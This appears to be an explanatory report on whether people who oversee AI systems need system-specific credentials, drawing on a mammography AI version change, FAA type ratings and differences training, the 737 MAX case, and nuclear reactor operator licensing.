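# Credentials for Overseeing Specific AI Systems: Type Ratings, Renewal and Transfer Between Versions

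## What an operator credential is and what it can cover

An operator credential is a formal record that a person may run or supervise a piece of equipment, or has shown they can do so competently. Some credentials, such as a medical licence, cover a whole field of work whatever equipment the holder uses. Others cover one kind of machine, such as the type rating a pilot needs to command a particular type of large or jet aircraft. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly hold a credential for their field but none for the specific system they supervise, even though vendors update those systems regularly. Whether they should also hold one for the system, and renew it when the system changes, is an open question.

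A hypothetical radiologist at an American hospital reads screening mammograms with Transpara, a commercial AI tool that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Last week the hospital replaced version 1.7 with version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's national screening programme. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, version 1.7 gave the top score to 642 and version 2.1 to 689, though 11 dropped from a 10 to a lower score. Among the 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, 23 rose to a 10 and 24 fell from it.

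So her tool got better on average, but it now scores some examinations differently, and the set that gets a 10 has changed. A score of 10 still means roughly what it did, since about one in eighteen examinations with that score was a screen-detected cancer under either version.

Her medical licence has no bearing on any of this. State boards do not license physicians by specialty, and the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, from the boards' association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), calls their licences "undifferentiated". *Physician Practice Drift* (2011), from North Carolina's board, describes a licence as generally giving the privilege of practising "the full breadth of medicine". The profession does hold her answerable for the tool's output. State board delegates adopted the FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence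 into Clinical Practice* (2024), under which, Law360 reported, a physician who fails to apply human judgment to AI output violates a professional duty.

She is therefore responsible for judging a tool, but her licence is no evidence that she can. Professional experience may not be evidence either. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes a US academic centre that introduced a release of Transpara 1.7 in March 2024. Its ten breast radiologists had between 5 and 21 years' experience, but none had used an AI mammography tool before. The radiologist reading the image made the final decision on whether to recall the patient, with no formal arbitration.

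### Who issues what

Credentialing terms vary because each industry developed its own. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Basic Guide to Credentialing Terminology* (2020) usefully defines a credential as formal recognition for someone who has met predetermined standards and keeps up with any renewal requirements.

A licence is a compulsory credential that gives a person time-limited permission to work in an occupation. A government agency or a body set up by statute issues it. Certification is voluntary and run by a non-governmental body, though some regulators rely on it when deciding whom to license. A certificate is usually just the document that records a credential. In US aviation, however, the basic permission that the government gives a pilot is called a "certificate", and it works as a licence.

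US federal regulations define a rating as a statement, added to a certificate, of special conditions, privileges or limitations. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires a type rating for any aircraft that weighs more than 12,500 pounds or has a turbojet engine. Endorsements rank below ratings and are an instructor's confirmation that a pilot has completed specific training.

*Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004) describes a privilege as permission to do particular things to patients in one hospital, which only that hospital's governing body can grant. The document is a letter to state inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare health programme. Under the letter, a licence or board certification is not a sufficient basis by itself. The medical staff must assess each practitioner's demonstrated ability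 at each task, rather than assume it, and must reassess it at least every 24 months, though CMS's interpretive guidelines only recommend that interval. Our radiologist's privileges match the work she does more closely than her other credentials do, and a hospital could in principle list "reading mammograms with Transpara" among them.

Currency and recertification both concern keeping a credential usable. The holder gains currency through recent practice, without anyone issuing it, and loses it by not practicing. eCFR's *Recent flight experience* normally requires a pilot in command to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days before carrying people, in the same type of aircraft where a type rating applies. Recertification is a repeated check, usually by the body that issued the credential, that the holder must pass for the credential to stay valid. A doctor who reads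 mammograms every day is current even if no one has examined her reading in ten years.

### Models, deployed systems and agents

How much a credential should cover depends partly on what the overseer is overseeing. A model is the trained mathematical function at the core of an AI tool. It takes in an image or text and produces a score, a label or more text. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and interface.

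The difference matters because behaviour depends on the whole deployed system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model may be capable of an unacceptable answer, but the developer's standing instructions prevent the finished product from giving it. Someone who reaches the same model through a programming interface, with different instructions, may get that answer. A version change is therefore any change to the deployed system that can alter its behaviour, including a rewrite of the instructions, even if the product keeps its name and version number.

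A hospital can use an AI mammography tool to advise the radiologist, to replace one of two human readers, or to decide which examinations get a second reader. The model can be identical in all three cases, but the job of catching its errors is quite different in each.

An AI agent is a deployed system that carries out a task over several steps by itself, choosing actions such as running code or sending messages. Its overseer has to monitor a series of actions, whereas the radiologist only has to accept or reject a single score.

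An overseer is a person whose job is to watch an AI system's work and who has the power to question, override or stop it. (Oversight here includes both stopping a system in real time, which Manheim and Homewood would call "control", and later review and governance, for which they mainly reserve the word "oversight".) Several people may oversee one system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist overrides wrong outputs, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a slow change in the tool's performance. These people need to know different things about the same software, so a credential has to specify the task as well as the system.

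### From a whole field to one site

For the radiologist, the possible scopes run from broad to narrow like this.

| Scope of the credential | What it would let her oversee | What would take her outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field | Any AI tool she uses as a doctor | Leaving medicine |
| Class of systems | Any tool that scores mammograms | A different kind of tool, such as one that drafts reports |
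| Named system | Transpara, in every version | A switch to another vendor |
| Version | Transpara 2.1 | The next update |
| System at one site | Transpara 2.1 as her hospital has set it up | A new hospital, or new local settings |

A narrower credential is better evidence about the work at hand, but it expires more often. Regulators have not always required a new credential when the product name changes. For pilots, US rules define a type as a make and basic model, including modifications that do not change its handling or flight characteristics. A type rating therefore falls between "named system" and "version" in the table, and its boundary depends on what the pilot would notice at the controls.

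The bottom row is there because two copies of one system can diverge if each hospital updates its own copy on its own patients' data, as Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A doctor who works at both hospitals could enter the same findings twice and get two diagnoses. A product that is identical at every site avoids this problem, but hospitals running the same release still differ in setting, users' roles, lines of authority and time pressure, all of which *Update Opacity* (2026) counts as part of a system's context of use. Existing practice is looser. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, does not require a hospital with several campuses to grant privileges separately for each, according to its *Credentialing and Privileging*.

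### Competence, access and approval

The Institute for Credentialing Excellence defines competence as the ability to perform a task to a prescribed minimum standard "in the specified environment". Two other kinds of permission are easy to confuse with an operator credential.

Access to an AI system is separate from the skill to oversee it. A hospital or vendor decides who gets an account based on whether the person is who she claims to be, whether her job calls for the system, and whether she is likely to misuse it. Gaube and colleagues list authority, meaning access and permissions, separately from skill among the things an overseer needs in order to intervene. A locum doctor can have a working login on her first morning without knowing where the tool tends to go wrong, while a researcher who has studied Transpara for years may have no login.

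Approval of a product is separate from the credential of the person operating it. Transpara 2.1 has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and carries the European CE mark, and both apply regardless of who uses it. US aviation rules make a similar distinction by defining "type" in two ways. For certifying pilots, the definition depends on handling and flight characteristics, and for certifying aircraft, it depends on similarity of design, so a change that is small under one definition may not be small under the other.

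### The argument for system-specific credentials

Some proposals would have clinicians qualify separately for each tool, and others would create an "AI driver's licence" for people who supervise agents. A credential for a particular system is justified only if five conditions are met.

1. Oversight depends on the overseer's competence. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight means little unless the person understands the system: its inputs and outputs, its parts, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Against this, oversight may fail mostly for reasons that no individual skill can repair, such as missing information, no power to stop the system, or targets that reward staff for accepting its output quickly.

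2. Much of that competence is specific to the system. People learn when to rely on a tool by using it, and in doing so build a mental model, a working picture of what it does and where it fails. But a radiologist who can read the image unaided may catch a wrong score from any vendor's tool, in which case medical skill is the thing to certify and her licence and specialty training already cover it.

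3. The competence lapses with time or with updates. Hatherley cites findings from 2019 that updates upset users' mental models and that the joint accuracy of person and machine then fell steeply. He adds the problem of update opacity, a user's inability to tell why the new version answers the same input differently from the old one. The same findings, though, include a recovery to the earlier level as people adjusted, and that could be over before an examiner had scheduled a retest.

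4. A check can measure it. Credentialing bodies already run performance examinations, in which candidates do the job in a simulated or real workplace, and an examiner could plant seeded errors, known faults hidden among normal cases. The trouble is that many AI errors may get past people through inattention on a routine shift, and a person who knows she is sitting a test pays attention.

5. The benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit is the harm that a better-prepared overseer prevents, and the cost includes training hours, examiners' time and the work that stops while people requalify. If every update suspended every holder at once, hospitals would have a reason to put updates off, and in the Norwegian data it was the newer version that gave 47 more screen-detected cancers the top score.

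All five have to hold for the same system at the same scope. A credential for mammography tools as a class would largely avoid constant retesting, because an update to Transpara would not affect it, but it would also be weaker evidence that the holder knows Transpara. The same scope may not suit both a medical device with numbered releases and an agent whose instructions its owner can rewrite in an afternoon.

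### Regulating the product or the organisation instead

The main rival view is that the law should regulate the product, or the organisation that uses it, rather than the individual. The European Union leans this way. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the EU's AI Act, Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, but neither article creates a personal credential.

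The same paper cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Their clinical training did not prevent these errors, which suggests working on the tool and the workflow before testing more people. The figure doesn't show whether practice with that particular tool would have helped.

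Gaube and colleagues warn that when oversight fails, blame can shift from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. A personal credential could make scapegoating easier. If a radiologist missed an error, for example, the hospital would have a signed record that she was fit to catch it.

The rival view still requires someone to assess individuals, because a deployer with a duty to assign competent people has to decide who is competent. Hospital privileges are already a credential that an organisation issues to a person for a task. A hospital would still need to find out whether its radiologists can catch a particular AI tool's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues expect that to be hard, because the criteria for compliance are difficult to make testable and standard evaluation methods may be inadequate.

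## How aviation decides when a new version needs new training

A hospital that updates its mammography tool has to work out for itself what its radiologists need to relearn. For US airlines, the FAA judges how much of a pilot's existing skill carries over to a new version of an aircraft and sets the minimum training for the rest. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (FAA Advisory Circular 120-53C, 2025) describes the method. The FAA used an earlier edition to evaluate the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months of each other, and investigators have since published much of what went wrong.

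### A permanent rating and the checks around it

US rules require a type rating for large aircraft, turbojet aircraft and powered-lift aircraft (which take off vertically and then fly on their wings). The FAA can also require one for other aircraft when it approves their design.

The FAA defines a type rating as a "one-time, permanent endorsement" on the pilot's certificate. A pilot earns it by completing the training and passing a practical test. Because the rating is permanent, it is weak evidence on its own that someone can fly the aircraft today, so proficiency checks and currency rules are also needed. For example, a pilot who has made no landings for a year still holds the rating but is no longer current and may not carry passengers as pilot in command.

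The FAA can also recommend currency requirements for a particular aircraft. Some important emergency procedures don't come up in every check, so a pilot could pass several checks in a row without practising them. The FAA can set a period within which each pilot must do such a procedure once. This period is typically six months for a critical emergency manoeuvre that differs between variants.

Under European rules, the type rating itself expires, and a pilot must revalidate it to keep using it. A credential for AI overseers could work the same way, or it could follow the American model, in which the full qualification happens once and every later check is lighter.

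### Grading the differences

US airline rules require training for a new variant to match the initial course for the type, unless the FAA finds that particular subjects, manoeuvres or procedures are unnecessary. A manufacturer can seek a shorter course through an evaluation.

A Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA staff, runs the evaluation. The manufacturer names a base aircraft, usually one that pilots already fly, and a candidate aircraft, which is the new one. It then lists the differences between them in two tables, one for design and one for manoeuvres. Each line records whether the difference affects how the aircraft flies, whether it changes a procedure, and what level of training and checking it requires. A difference that affects neither flight safety nor what the pilot must know or do gets no level.

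The levels run from A to E. These examples come from the FAA's own sample tables and explanations.

| Level | Minimum training | Example of a difference | Check at the same level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | Guidance bars on the display start at 12 degrees instead of 8 | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | An optional alert about the autopilot | An oral or written test, or a self-test on a computer |
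| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | Pilots tune the radios through a new control unit | A task on a similar device |
| D | Practice on a device that flies manoeuvres in real time | A speedbrake with variable positions | A check of the affected manoeuvres or systems on such a device |
| E | A high-grade full flight simulator, or the aircraft | In some cases, a head-up display | A full proficiency check |

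The FAA reserves Level A training only for changes that are familiar or obvious and for ones that do no harm if the pilot forgets them, because it assumes that a pilot who has read about the change has understood it. Sending users the release notes for a software update is comparable to Level A training. By the FAA's standard, release notes would not be enough for a change that users cannot see and that matters if they forget it.

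At Level C the pilot has to practise, because knowing about the difference is not enough. Level D is for skills that a pilot can't learn separately and then combine. The same change can need different levels of training and checking. In the sample table, the new radio control unit needs Level C training but only Level A checking.

The board then enters the highest levels from the differences tables in a master differences requirements table, with base aircraft across the top and candidate aircraft down the side. In one of the FAA's sample tables, which uses letters for aircraft names, the cell in row XXX and column YYY contains "D/C". This means that a pilot qualified on the YYY who is moving to the XXX needs at least Level D training and then at least a Level C check. She would practise manoeuvres on a device that responds in real time. An examiner would then check her on the systems or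 manoeuvres the board had chosen, and could use a simpler device. The next cell in the row, for pilots coming from the ZZZ, contains "Not Evaluated", so those pilots have no approved shortened training.

The requirements can also depend on the direction of the move. In another sample table, moving from the YYY to the ZZZ requires C/B, while moving back requires B/C. The FAA's *737 FSB Report* (2022) has separate entries for pilots moving from the older 737-800 to the 737-8, a version of the MAX, and for pilots moving the other way.

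The method also covers aircraft already in service. When an airline modifies one, an FAA inspector judges whether the change affects knowledge or skills that matter to flight safety. If it does, the airline should supply an analysis of the change and a training proposal. The nearest AI equivalent is a hospital changing the settings of its own copy of a tool.

### When the rating itself changes

Aircraft that share a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, also share a type rating as long as the training differences go no higher than Level D. The FAA reasons that a pilot facing Level D differences has skills to learn but doesn't need a full course on a new aircraft. Level E usually involves significant differences in handling. The pilot then needs a high-fidelity simulator to learn or keep the skills, and the FAA normally creates a separate rating. This fits the legal definition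 of a type for pilots, which also depends on handling.

There are exceptions in both directions. Two aircraft from one manufacturer with different type certificates get different ratings even when the differences between them are no higher than Level D, although the FAA can treat the ratings as "common" and give pilots credit for what they already know. A head-up display or a synthetic view of the terrain may require Level E training but not a new rating, because the pilot has to learn a demanding new skill but is still flying the same type.

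When versions of an aircraft share one certificate, which of them a pilot's credential covers depends on how well existing pilots cope with each version, whatever the manufacturer names it.

### Testing whether skill carries over

The board can assess a change by analysis, without a test flight, if the change does not affect handling, makes no significant difference to systems or procedures, and needs no more than Level A or B training. Typical cases are a higher maximum weight, a minor avionics upgrade, or the conversion of a passenger aircraft into a freighter. For larger changes, the FAA has six tests, T1 to T6, and uses only the ones it needs.

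T1 is for a manufacturer that expects Level A or B. Pilots take a flight check in the base aircraft, to establish how well they normally fly, and then a check in the candidate aircraft that covers the differences. If they pass, the FAA assigns Level A or B. If they fail, the manufacturer generally has to go on to T2 and T3. A manufacturer that expects a higher level can skip T1.

T2 compares handling, and its design is the most useful part of the method for learning whether competence carries over to a new version. The test pilots are trained, experienced and current on the base aircraft and have had no training on the candidate. When choosing them, the board also considers what other experience would bias the result. The pilots fly selected normal and abnormal manoeuvres from a proficiency check, first in the base aircraft and then in the candidate. A safety pilot from the manufacturer sits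 alongside and may run checklists or set up systems, but may not give any help that affects handling. The board assesses whether the pilots meet the required standard and how much harder the manoeuvres are in the candidate.

If the pilots perform acceptably without training, the two aircraft are similar enough for Level B, C or D. If they do not, the FAA assigns Level E and a separate rating. If the pilots took a course first, a good performance could come from the course, and the board would learn little about how well their skills from the old aircraft carried over. A hospital could run the same test by asking radiologists used to Transpara 1.7 to read a set of examinations with version 2.1 before they are briefed on it.

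T2 has limits. It covers only the manoeuvres in the test plan. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on how many pilots take part, and the board's chair may accept an analysis instead of a flight.

T3 tests the proposed training. Pilots take the manufacturer's differences course and then a check, then fly in realistic conditions, with ordinary routes, weather and air traffic control. The FAA adds this last step because a check covers only a small part of what a pilot knows and can do, under tightly controlled conditions. If the pilots fail because the course was poor, the manufacturer can revise it and try again with different pilots. Repeated failure at Level D can lead to Level E. A manufacturer that fails at one level generally can't ask for a lower one unless the aircraft, the technology or the training method has changed significantly.

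The remaining tests cover narrower cases. T4 is for anyone who wants looser currency requirements than the board originally set. T5 validates a full type-rating course, either for a new aircraft or for one that has failed T2 or T3. T6 determines whether takeoffs and landings in one aircraft count towards recent experience in another. Pilots, again with no training in the candidate aircraft, make at least three takeoffs and three landings in it without the autopilot.

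### What Boeing wanted from the 737 MAX evaluation

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. Two parts of the FAA had to approve it. One decided whether the aircraft was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, compared it with the previous generation, the 737 NG, and decided how much training NG pilots would need. The two had different staff and reporting lines, according to the statement of facts in Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department.

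Boeing wanted no more than Level B. A pilot could finish Level B training on a tablet in a few hours, anywhere. Level D generally meant travelling to a full flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, while the airline lost the revenue from that pilot's flights. Level E would have added the price of a new type rating. In December 2014 a Boeing technical pilot wrote that if the company lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing it "tens of millions of dollars".

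The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the pressure behind this aim in more detail. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. It openly criticises both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes internal documents at length. The programme's chief project engineer told the staff that Level B or less "was a design objective". In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided what training to require, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

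In a December 2011 contract, Boeing also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Boeing would separately cover certain training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. The committee's staff estimated that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, which is probably too high. The estimate assumes a simulator requirement would automatically have triggered the $1 million payments, and it reaches that total only if it includes 115 aircraft that Southwest had an option to buy but had not ordered.

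Boeing's managers gave the committee's staff a different reason for wanting the two aircraft to match. A pilot may fly an NG and a MAX on the same day, and they argued that it is safer if she doesn't have to keep remembering which one she is in. Researchers have studied pilots who fly several variants, and the concern is reasonable. It is a good reason to build similar aircraft, but it doesn't justify leaving a remaining difference out of the training.

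In a May 2015 memo, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group pushed back, listing six systems on the MAX that might need more than Level B training. The group thought one of them, direct lift control, would need training in a full flight simulator. The list did not include the software that later played a part in both crashes. The FAA later accepted that Boeing had resolved the group's concerns.

### What the evaluators did not know

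That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the NG, and their size and position made its nose pitch up in a tight turn at high speed. MCAS corrected this by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it to keep handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2020).

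In June 2015 Boeing told the training evaluators that MCAS could activate only in that kind of turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Passenger flights would not normally make such a turn. Boeing then widened the speed range to Mach 0.2 to 0.8, which covered nearly all the speeds at which the aircraft flew, including those around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA staff assessing airworthiness about the change but, according to the Justice Department's statement of facts, did not tell the training evaluators.

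The evaluators provisionally chose Level B in August 2016, partly because they believed that MCAS operated only in high-speed turns. Boeing's chief technical pilot acknowledged at the time that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". Three months later he encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man corrected the evaluators. Within days Boeing asked them to delete MCAS from the draft board report, saying it was "outside normal operating envelope", and Boeing repeated the request in January 2017.

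The FAA's report, published in July 2017, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Pilot manuals and training materials also left it out. The House committee's staff found that the FAA put the length of the approved computer course at about two hours.

Boeing admitted in the settlement that it had conspired, through two employees, to defraud the evaluators, but a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud charges in 2022. The Justice Department later found that Boeing had breached the settlement, and a further agreement again states that the training decision was based on incomplete and inaccurate information.

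Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff on March 10, 2019, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights. The United States grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

### Design failures and training failures

The crashes had causes besides too little training, and no pilot course would have fixed them. MCAS could act on a false reading from a single sensor of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was a refurbished part with a 21-degree error that mechanics did not detect when they installed it. An alert meant to warn the crew that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work, because Boeing had left it inoperative on aircraft without an optional display.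 Captain Chesley Sullenberger told Congress that the original MCAS "was fatally flawed and should never have been approved".

Boeing's design and training decisions both depended on how it assumed pilots would react. The company did not treat an MCAS failure as critical because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly. But in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee's staff found that Boeing did not give the FAA this result. If a design is safe only when pilots react within a few seconds, someone has to show that ordinary pilots can do so, and train them if they can't.

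Training failed airline pilots, who did not know MCAS existed and had never practised dealing with it. Mica Endsley, a human factors expert and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in a simulator. In her view, pilots need training that gives them an accurate mental model of new automation.

Nobody can say whether simulator training would have prevented the crashes. A session that showed MCAS working normally might have done little to prepare pilots for a false activation, and the test pilot's slow response suggests that even a skilled pilot could struggle. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive and Boeing sent a message to operators, but the Ethiopian aircraft still crashed four months later. The second crash is some evidence that written instructions were not enough, but it is also what one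 would expect if the design was too dangerous for any reasonable amount of training to compensate.

The case also exposes a weakness in T2. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, so a working MCAS would have helped it pass a handling comparison. The dangerous behaviour appeared only when a sensor sent MCAS bad data. Pilots who flew the MAX without training would have encountered that behaviour only if someone who knew about it had put it in the test plan. An AI update could cause the same problem if the new version matched the old one on ordinary cases but failed differently on rare ones.

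### The simulator requirement

After an evaluation of the modified MCAS in March 2019, a draft FAA board report required ground training on the system but no simulator session, as AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* reported. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

A new draft in October 2020 contained five simulator scenarios for every pilot moving to the MAX or returning to it after the grounding, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements*. AINonline's *FAA Issues Draft Report on 737 Max Training* (2020) described one exercise in which each pilot would see MCAS activate during a stall, or the approach to one, and then recover while flying manually.

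The FAA and a joint board with other regulators concluded that pilots needed ground training and full flight simulator training before operating the MAX. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) adds that the evaluation identified further topics for special emphasis in recurrent training. The joint board also found that three areas of a proposed checklist for unreliable airspeed readings might need refinement.

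Within about eighteen months, the FAA went from requiring no simulator training to requiring a session. Boeing had not finished revising the software at the time of the earlier draft, which may explain some of the change, but the levels still leave a lot of room for judgement. The FAA did not need to create a new type rating to require the simulator session. It kept the MAX under the 737 rating and added the training.

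The FAA's board tied that training to a software release. An appendix to its report covers the ground and flight training that pilots need for a MAX with version P12.1.2 of the flight control computer software. This requirement is much narrower than the type rating, and it shows that a regulator can attach training to a software version without changing the main credential. A later FAA draft adds another member of the family, the 737-7, and updates the training and currency sections again.

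The FAA also added special ground and simulator training for pilots of the older 737 NG, because its warning, air data and stabiliser trim systems were similar to those on the MAX. This points to a problem with using current pilots as the standard. T2 can show that pilots handle the new version about as well as the old one, but if they were underprepared for some emergencies on the old one, they could be just as underprepared on the new one and still meet that standard.

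### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The 2025 circular implements parts of it.

Several of the changes address what went wrong with MCAS. For large airliners, the FAA now expects manufacturers to tell the training evaluators about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The same applies to software that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules. MCAS would have fit both descriptions. Manufacturers should also explain their assumptions about how pilots will respond to serious failures that have no track record in service, and how long pilots have before the effects get worse. The evaluation now includes human factors, the study of how people perform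 with equipment.

Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reported that, for airliners with 30 or more seats, the board's test pilots must now also include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers. In 2019, Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the US accident investigation board, had argued that a manufacturer selling worldwide must make sure that pilots worldwide can operate its aircraft. Tests with FAA pilots alone would be poor evidence of that. Similarly, a hospital that tested an AI update only with its most enthusiastic radiologists would have poor evidence that its other radiologists could use it.

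These reforms still depend on the information the manufacturer provides. The manufacturer identifies the differences, proposes the tests and agrees the success criteria with the FAA in advance, although the board decides the outcome. The circular is non-binding guidance, but the duty to disclose safety-critical information is statutory. A manufacturer could still mislead the evaluators by concealing a change, but it would now be breaking a more specific rule.

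The circular also deals with changes that build up over time. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. If evaluators compare each version only with the one before, they can approve a long series of small changes without checking how much the latest version differs from the first. The former head of the MAX programme told the House committee's staff that the 737 Classic, the generation before the NG, was too different for a pilot to be expected to fly all three generations on any given day.

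FAA (2013), the edition in force when the board evaluated the MAX, defined the base aircraft only as one that the applicant identifies as a reference. The FAA now wants a base aircraft that shows both the most significant differences and the total change over the design's life. It also recognises that many differences together can require training above Level D even when no single one would. It doesn't specify how many differences it takes, so the board still has to judge that for each aircraft.

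## Credentials tied to one reactor, train, ship or crane

A pilot's type rating belongs to the pilot and covers an aircraft type wherever she flies it. Other industries with dangerous equipment set the scope of their credentials differently. A US reactor operator's licence covers a named plant and ends when the operator leaves the company. A European train driver carries a general licence plus a certificate listing the vehicles and lines he may drive. Ships' officers take one general course in electronic charts and then learn each ship's equipment on board. American crane operators need both an outside certificate and an evaluation by their employer.

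### Reactor operators

Under Part 55 of its regulations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who works the controls of an existing commercial reactor, and the senior operators who direct them. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* limits each licence to the facility for which the NRC issued it and to the controls it specifies. The licence expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company or the company decides the operator no longer needs it.

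During the licence's maximum term of six years, the operator goes through consecutive requalification programmes of no more than 24 months each. She has to pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The standard programme also lists manoeuvres to practise, as far as they apply to the plant. She practises some every year, such as handling a shutdown or a loss of coolant, and others every two years, such as responding to control rods that will not move. Plants can use a simulator for what they can't safely do on the reactor. With NRC approval, they can also replace the standard list with a programme based on their own analysis of the job.

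The currency rule for power reactor operators is stricter than the one for pilots. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming her duties.

The company runs most of this itself. The NRC approves the requalification programme, can ask for copies of the examinations, and can give the tests itself instead of accepting the company's certification. At renewal it also considers the operator's record, including any notices of violation.

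During those six years, engineers replace equipment and managers revise procedures at the plant. Part 55 does not require a new licence for each change, but the standard programme must keep every operator "cognizant of facility design changes, procedure changes, and facility license changes". Part 55 has no counterpart to the FAA's five levels of difference, so the plant's training staff must decide how much instruction a change needs.

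The safety record does not show that a licence for one plant ensures competence there. The operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, held NRC licences in March 1979, when a valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. They misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found serious deficiencies in their training. The simulator they trained on differed from their control room and could not reproduce the conditions they faced.

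No US commercial reactor has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but it is hard to tell how much licensing contributed. Plants also changed their equipment, procedures and control rooms after the accident, and every reactor operator has a licence, so there is no unlicensed group to compare them with. The case for the current scheme rests mainly on what went wrong at Three Mile Island, which supports realistic practice more strongly than it supports tying a licence to one reactor.

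### Why the NRC does not license people to a reactor design

The NRC had to defend tying operators' qualifications to a location when it wrote Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors. The rules took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. One commenter wanted operators to be able to qualify on a specific reactor design as well as at a location, which would let a person in a central control room run identical reactors at several remote sites.

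In its replies to the comments, NRC (2026) said it was impractical to license an operator to a product. Two companies with the same reactor model may have different reporting lines, training programmes, operating procedures and technical specifications (the limits within which a plant must operate), so an operator who knew the machine perfectly could still follow the wrong procedure.

The NRC changed the wording of Part 53 to make clear that an operator's licence can cover more than one reactor. Each reactor is legally a separate facility, even when two stand side by side, and some US operators already hold licences for more than one unit at a site. The reactors on one licence need not be in the same place, but they must be comparable, and the operator's employer must hold the licences for all of them.

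The scope of these credentials therefore depends as much on how the employer runs the equipment as on the equipment itself. In mammography, the same approach would let one credential cover every hospital in a group that uses the same release of an AI tool under the same procedures, but not a rival hospital using that release.

An operator who changes companies still needs a licence for the new plant, but eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* allows the NRC to waive some or all of the initial examination. The applicant can support her case for a waiver with recent experience at a comparable facility, a record of safe performance and proof of current qualifications.

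Another commenter objected to the six-year expiry because it could be shorter than a single fuel cycle in some very small reactors. The NRC kept the limit. It replied that renewal is a periodic check that the operator is still medically fit and capable, which doesn't depend on the length of a fuel cycle.

Part 53 also requires companies to keep their training simulators up to date with the plant. Once the reactor has fuel, the simulator's models must replicate its most recent fuel load. If the simulator and the plant differ, the company must promptly correct the discrepancy or justify leaving it. A commenter wanted the word "promptly" removed, but the NRC refused because operators who have learned a simulator's wrong behaviour may respond wrongly in a real event. Similarly, a person who trained on last year's release of an AI system could respond wrongly when overseeing the current one.

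### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

For some new reactors, Part 53 does away with individual licences. These are "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants whose safety does not depend on anyone doing anything. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria, and the NRC must find that a design meets all of them:

1. The plant meets the safety performance criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident.
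2. The risk assessment shows acceptable results for the analysed events, again without human action.
3. An analysis of who or what performs each function shows that no function required for safety relies on a person.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and those features do not need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. No important human action is necessary for adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

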